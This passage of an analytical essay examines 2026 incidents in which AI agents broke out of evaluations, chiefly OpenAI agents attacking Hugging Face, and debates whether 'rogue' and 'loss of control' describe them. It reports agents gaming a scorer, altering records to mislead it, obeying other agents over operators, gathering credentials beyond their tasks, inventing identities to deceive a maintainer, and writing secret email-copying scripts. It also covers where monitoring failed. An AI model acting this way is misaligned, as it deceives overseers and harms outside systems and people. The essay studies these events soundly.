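For about 60 of the 100, understanding the scorer was the main reason. GPT-5.6 Sol did the classifying, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check its work closely. They also warned that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and that it had taken part in the attack. The overall pattern is still convincing, because the messages on the board show the same preoccupation with the scorer.

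### Did the agents defy anyone?

Most of this looks like over-eager pursuit of a task. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The article added that OpenAI's models might not have considered their work cheating. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read are evidence against that. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task and sometimes asked whether it was ethical, but they rarely stopped. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

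More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it. A few refused. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped it. Across all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did.

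The best evidence of defiance is that, in small tests, about 7% of the agents altered the record of some of their actions because they expected the scorer to read it. The agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. This is less reassuring than it seems, because Wijk and colleagues relied on the same records for their investigation and could not rule out that they had missed subtler changes.

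The agents showed little sign of the self-preservation that Omohundro predicted. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs or ruin their chance of passing, so the others could learn. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, decided its chances were already poor and wrote, "Sacrifice rational." When Hugging Face locked the agents out, some waited for their access to return, and one told the board that the access was gone.

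The agents' cooperation, on the other hand, supports an assumption that Karnofsky struggled to defend in 2022: that many AI systems would work together against people's wishes. Agents with different tasks divided up the work, and some coordinated hundreds of others. However, most were copies of one model and shared a problem. OpenAI thinks the habit of cooperating came from training models to work in teams. The agents also got in each other's way, and one complained on the board that another had ignored its requests to pause.

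Agents could follow instructions on the board in place of their operator's. OpenAI described an agent that stopped because it thought the next step would do unauthorised harm, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. In trying to pass an exam, other agents lost sight of their assignments and gathered access and credentials for the group. One of them wrote, "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Gathering useful resources for no particular purpose is a mild version of what theorists of power-seeking feared.

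### What OpenAI could have prevented

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments, and had failed to act on them. OpenAI admitted much of this. An internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these findings were. Their repairs cleared the board as a side effect, and the evaluations resumed.

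OpenAI had also run the evaluation with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure what the models could do. It had a monitoring system that reads a model's reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimated that the system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, with and without ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. These safeguards could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. This is strong evidence that the test conditions mattered, but a hundredfold reduction may not be enough at this scale. If 1,000 of 20,000 agents would attack without the safeguards, about ten would still attack with them. Even a few could matter, since the message board had started with one agent's request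 for help.

The fault had also appeared earlier, in less conspicuous ways. OpenAI found that complicated kinds of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced them. In one case, an agent told to recreate a software package obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) put the break-in in its headline but also mentioned agents that cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

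This history supports critics of the rogue-AI picture. The model was already misaligned while it was working and earning high scores, and an evaluator who took ordinary cheating seriously in May would have had a better warning than one who was waiting for an escape. But it also supports the picture's defenders, because the earlier misalignment did lead to an escape. Assigning the two problems to separate teams that never speak to each other would be hard to justify.

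OpenAI's response addressed all three explanations. It isolated its test environments more strictly and now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests its strongest models with tools. Staff who receive a severe alert should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. To deal with the over-eagerness, OpenAI is rewarding models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and training them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. These last measures go beyond containment, since an AI that stops when its task is impossible would be safer even in an environment that doesn't restrict it.

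Outsiders cannot yet tell how well any of this works. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, could not run the research model themselves, and agreed that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. The questions they had agreed to investigate did not include how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to study such root causes and accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

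### Wrong targets, false identities and a secret copy

Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models got into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Hindustan Times reported that someone had connected these tests to the internet by mistake. One model reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Another uploaded a malicious software package that real systems then installed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read a person's private information after its attempts to abort failed. A fourth model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping.

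Operator error explains these cases better than defiance. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* notes that in some of the year's incidents the operators had told the models they were in a simulation. If an agent attacks a company because its instructions say the company is imaginary, it is following orders. The remedy is to check the connection before the test, and perhaps also to train the model to stop when the simulation starts to look real. The attempted abort and the retreat suggest that some models already do this, if unreliably.

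An incident at the UK AI Security Institute comes closer to defiance. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes the institute's account of an agent that tried to slip malicious code into a public software project during a security test. The agent invented several people and used them to persuade a real maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking a new identity. Unlike most of the concealment in the Hugging Face case, this was aimed at people. But the agent was trying to succeed at a hacking exercise, and there is no sign that it wanted anything afterwards.

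An incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November fits none of the explanations neatly. Cornelißen (2026), in *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie*, describes an internal research model that was writing a document about health and fitness during a training run on 17 October. When its working memory filled up, the software replaced the conversation history with a summary, as it routinely does. The summary was accurate, but the agent began looking for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned, assumed that a colleague had reset its environment, and wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised address. It never ran them, no email went out, and OpenAI's automated monitoring caught the behaviour.

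The agent had abandoned its assigned task, so it was not pursuing that task too eagerly, and it was not defying anyone, because nobody was trying to stop it. Although it acted secretly, an agent that forgets what it is doing and invents another job looks more like a malfunction of the kind Stix and colleagues described. OpenAI thought the cause might be training that teaches models to resist prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in text that an AI reads, but it was uncertain. If that guess is right, a safety measure contributed to the fault, and stronger containment would not fix the cause.

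### "It's your dog"

Another group of critics objects to the word "rogue" because, they say, it lets companies escape responsibility. They argue that the rogue-AI picture hides the people who built, tested and deployed the system, whereas the narrowing argument is that it hides quiet failures.

Deven Desai, a scholar of technology law and ethics at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026) that only humans go rogue, and that headlines about rogue agents suggest the companies could have done little to stop them. In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a teenager starts what he thinks is a computer game about nuclear war, and the military computer he has reached keeps playing after he switches the game off. Desai sees an old lesson here, that software will try every way of reaching its goal if nobody specifies what it may not do.

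The journalist Eoin Higgins made a similar argument about later incidents, in which OpenAI agents collecting data got into Australian and American government databases. In *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, Higgins (2026) argued that "rogue" implies an independent decision to do something prohibited, and that these agents did not appear to have been under any prohibition. He wrote that OpenAI could simply have told them not to hack.

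Desai and Higgins are right about responsibility, but their account of the missing limits does not fit the Hugging Face case well. The ExploitGym instructions clearly told agents to use only the specified flaw, and one agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server, not on Hugging Face. OpenAI's hundredfold figure partly supports Higgins, because instructions and safeguards together can make a large difference, but OpenAI did not separate the effect of the instructions from that of the safeguards.

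The disagreement also depends on what "rogue" means. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* uses "rogue" for an agent that acts beyond the task it was given. The Hugging Face agents clearly went rogue in that sense. They probably did in Higgins's sense too, unless software cannot decide anything. They did not go rogue in the sense used in popular fiction, where the machine turns against its makers.

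Glyn Moody's Techdirt article shows that a person can reject the word "rogue" and still be alarmed. He called the term an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and obscures important issues. He then described the incidents in detail and reported that they had led researchers to call for a slowdown.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for the assumptions behind such language in 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found that many papers present humans and machines as competitors, and that a considerable number link loss of control to consciousness, sentience or moral feeling. They wanted researchers to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how people build AI into institutions.

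Their sample limits what they can show about the field. They searched for papers that paired AI with existential or catastrophic risk, or that mentioned rogue or uncontrollable AI, so dramatic scenarios were bound to dominate. They left out blogs, where Christiano and Critch had published their less dramatic stories, and they searched in September 2024, long before the break-ins. The incidents still support part of their complaint. The agents did not need consciousness to break into Hugging Face, so a regulator who waited for evidence of consciousness would have missed the danger. How OpenAI set up its tests also mattered a great deal.

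Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University in Canada, connected the excuse to less dramatic harms in an interview with The Indian Express. She said companies switch between two descriptions of AI. When the harm is spectacular, they present the system as autonomous and surprising. "When the harm is mundane and attributable, the system is a mere tool", and the fault lies with whoever misused it. If she is right, the pension adviser's makers would point out that the customer chose the pension, rather than call the system rogue.

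It is less clear how much the word has protected anyone. OpenAI wrote that the incident should never have happened and listed its own failures, though an outside company had already discovered the attack. About a dozen American states have sued OpenAI, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. California's complaint of 17 November cites the Hugging Face attack, demands civil penalties and accuses the company of testing dangerous models without proper oversight. The courts have not yet ruled on that accusation. Bruce Schneier, who in 2023 had expected people to see new AI risks long before they arrived, compared the company to the owner of a dog that bites someone. "It's your dog," he told the news agency, so the owner can't say that it went rogue.

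### Already a loss of control?

Stuart Russell drew a very different conclusion from the same events. "We are already seeing significant loss of control events happening," he told the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit in November. He said that OpenAI's agents had escaped, broken into Hugging Face and then come back to take over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. In OpenAI's milder account, the agents gained full administrator access to one research cluster by 19 July, a security alert led staff to start stopping the runs the same day, and no customer data or products were affected.

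Whether Russell is right depends on how loss of control is defined. Under the 2026 international report's definition, control is lost only if regaining it is extremely costly or impossible, and OpenAI regained it within days of noticing. Under the EU Code, it is enough that a company cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and OpenAI could not reliably direct these agents. In September, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI also adopted a broad definition, covering systems that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop.

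Russell explained the attack by saying that OpenAI had asked the agents to do well in an exam and that they went to steal information to do so. He did not claim that they had rebelled. This supports the defenders who say that "loss of control" has always meant more than revolt, since one of the best-known people to warn about it applied the phrase to agents that were over-eager to do the task they were given.

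Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology", thought the same evidence showed a failure of ordinary safeguards. The Indian Express reported that they had revised some of their views, because companies had been worse at basic controls than the two had expected and agents had become better at exploiting weak ones. But they did not think humans were losing control, since the agents were still working on their assigned tasks, people could intervene, and there was little evidence of persistent goals. They wanted companies to be liable for harm their agents cause, during testing as well as after release.

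Their description is mostly accurate, though some agents had by their own account drifted away from their tasks. The label matters in practice because companies need better security if weak containment was the cause, but better training if badly specified objectives were. Narayanan and Kapoor would see a strong case for slowing AI development only if agents began to defeat serious attempts to control them. OpenAI's tests had left out many of its safeguards, so the July attack is weak evidence of how an agent would fare against all of them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was less willing to wait. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

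### Eleven incidents a day

A few famous cases cannot show whether such events are becoming more common. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that tracks reported incidents, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March.

At that rate the Centre counted about 340 incidents in a month. Companies had announced only a handful of break-ins, so most of the incidents must have been smaller events. Hindustan Times, which reported the figures, did not explain what qualifies as an incident or which sources the Centre searches, so readers cannot tell how many were escapes, disobedience or ordinary faults. The breakdown matters for the dispute because 340 attempts to evade shutdown would be much more alarming than 340 coding assistants deleting the wrong file.

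The rise is small, about 8%, and has several possible causes. People may have been using more agents. If use had doubled since March, incidents per agent would have fallen by almost half. People may also have become more willing to report odd behaviour, because the Hugging Face attack was in the news for much of the period.

The count also depends on when companies disclose what they know. In May, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and some posed as its administrator. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, reported in September that the company had withheld this, so an August count of public reports could not have included it. Higgins cited an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had taken problematic steps, some of them in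 tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Even excluding those from tests, the companies may know of far more cases than the public does.

Quiet failures are the least likely to be included in such a count. Hindustan Times defined loss-of-control incidents broadly, saying they can "build up gradually through silent performance drift and weakening human monitoring". But a daily rate can only include events with dates, and neither the pension adviser's slant nor the ministry's loss of skill has one. If an auditor did find the slant, 180,000 bad recommendations might be counted as one incident.

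OpenAI has begun to publish some of the less dramatic cases itself. In a post of 20 July, it described minor misbehaviour by a model in internal use, such as a failed attempt, for no good reason, to get into other employees' computing environments. In September it announced a system for disclosing unexpected or concerning behaviour, along with six more instances. The email scripts came to light two months later. Such reports could eventually reveal more about quiet misalignment than a count of break-ins does, but OpenAI chooses what to include.

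### A ban that begins at the point of sale

In September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, according to Hindustan Times. The declaration asks for common standards across countries, compulsory testing before release, and a law to keep any system that fails safety and control benchmarks off the market.

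The proposal goes beyond better sandboxes, because it would make the sale of a model depend on how it behaves. But it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the ban applies only to models on the market and the model behind most of the attack was for internal research only. The agents broke out during testing, and the declaration calls for more testing. Rules for that stage would have to cover how companies test, including who watches the agents and who can stop a run.

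Its effect on quieter failures depends on whether the benchmarks test the quality of a model's advice as well as its ability to escape or resist shutdown. If they do, a regulator could keep a model that gives badly slanted advice off the market. The ministry would still need checks on its staff. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, came closer to addressing this need when she called for assurance that covers "both the AI itself and the system around it".

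Financial regulators were already considering the systems around AI models. In June, before the break-ins, the Reserve Bank of India had published draft guidance for the institutions it regulates. It proposed that they classify their models by factors such as autonomy and the actions a model can take, keep people in charge of them, and be able to override, suspend or switch off any of them. A bank that followed it would have to keep staff who can overrule its software, which the ministry failed to do. But a model that only makes recommendations would probably rank low on autonomy, so the bank would have little reason to examine its advice closely.
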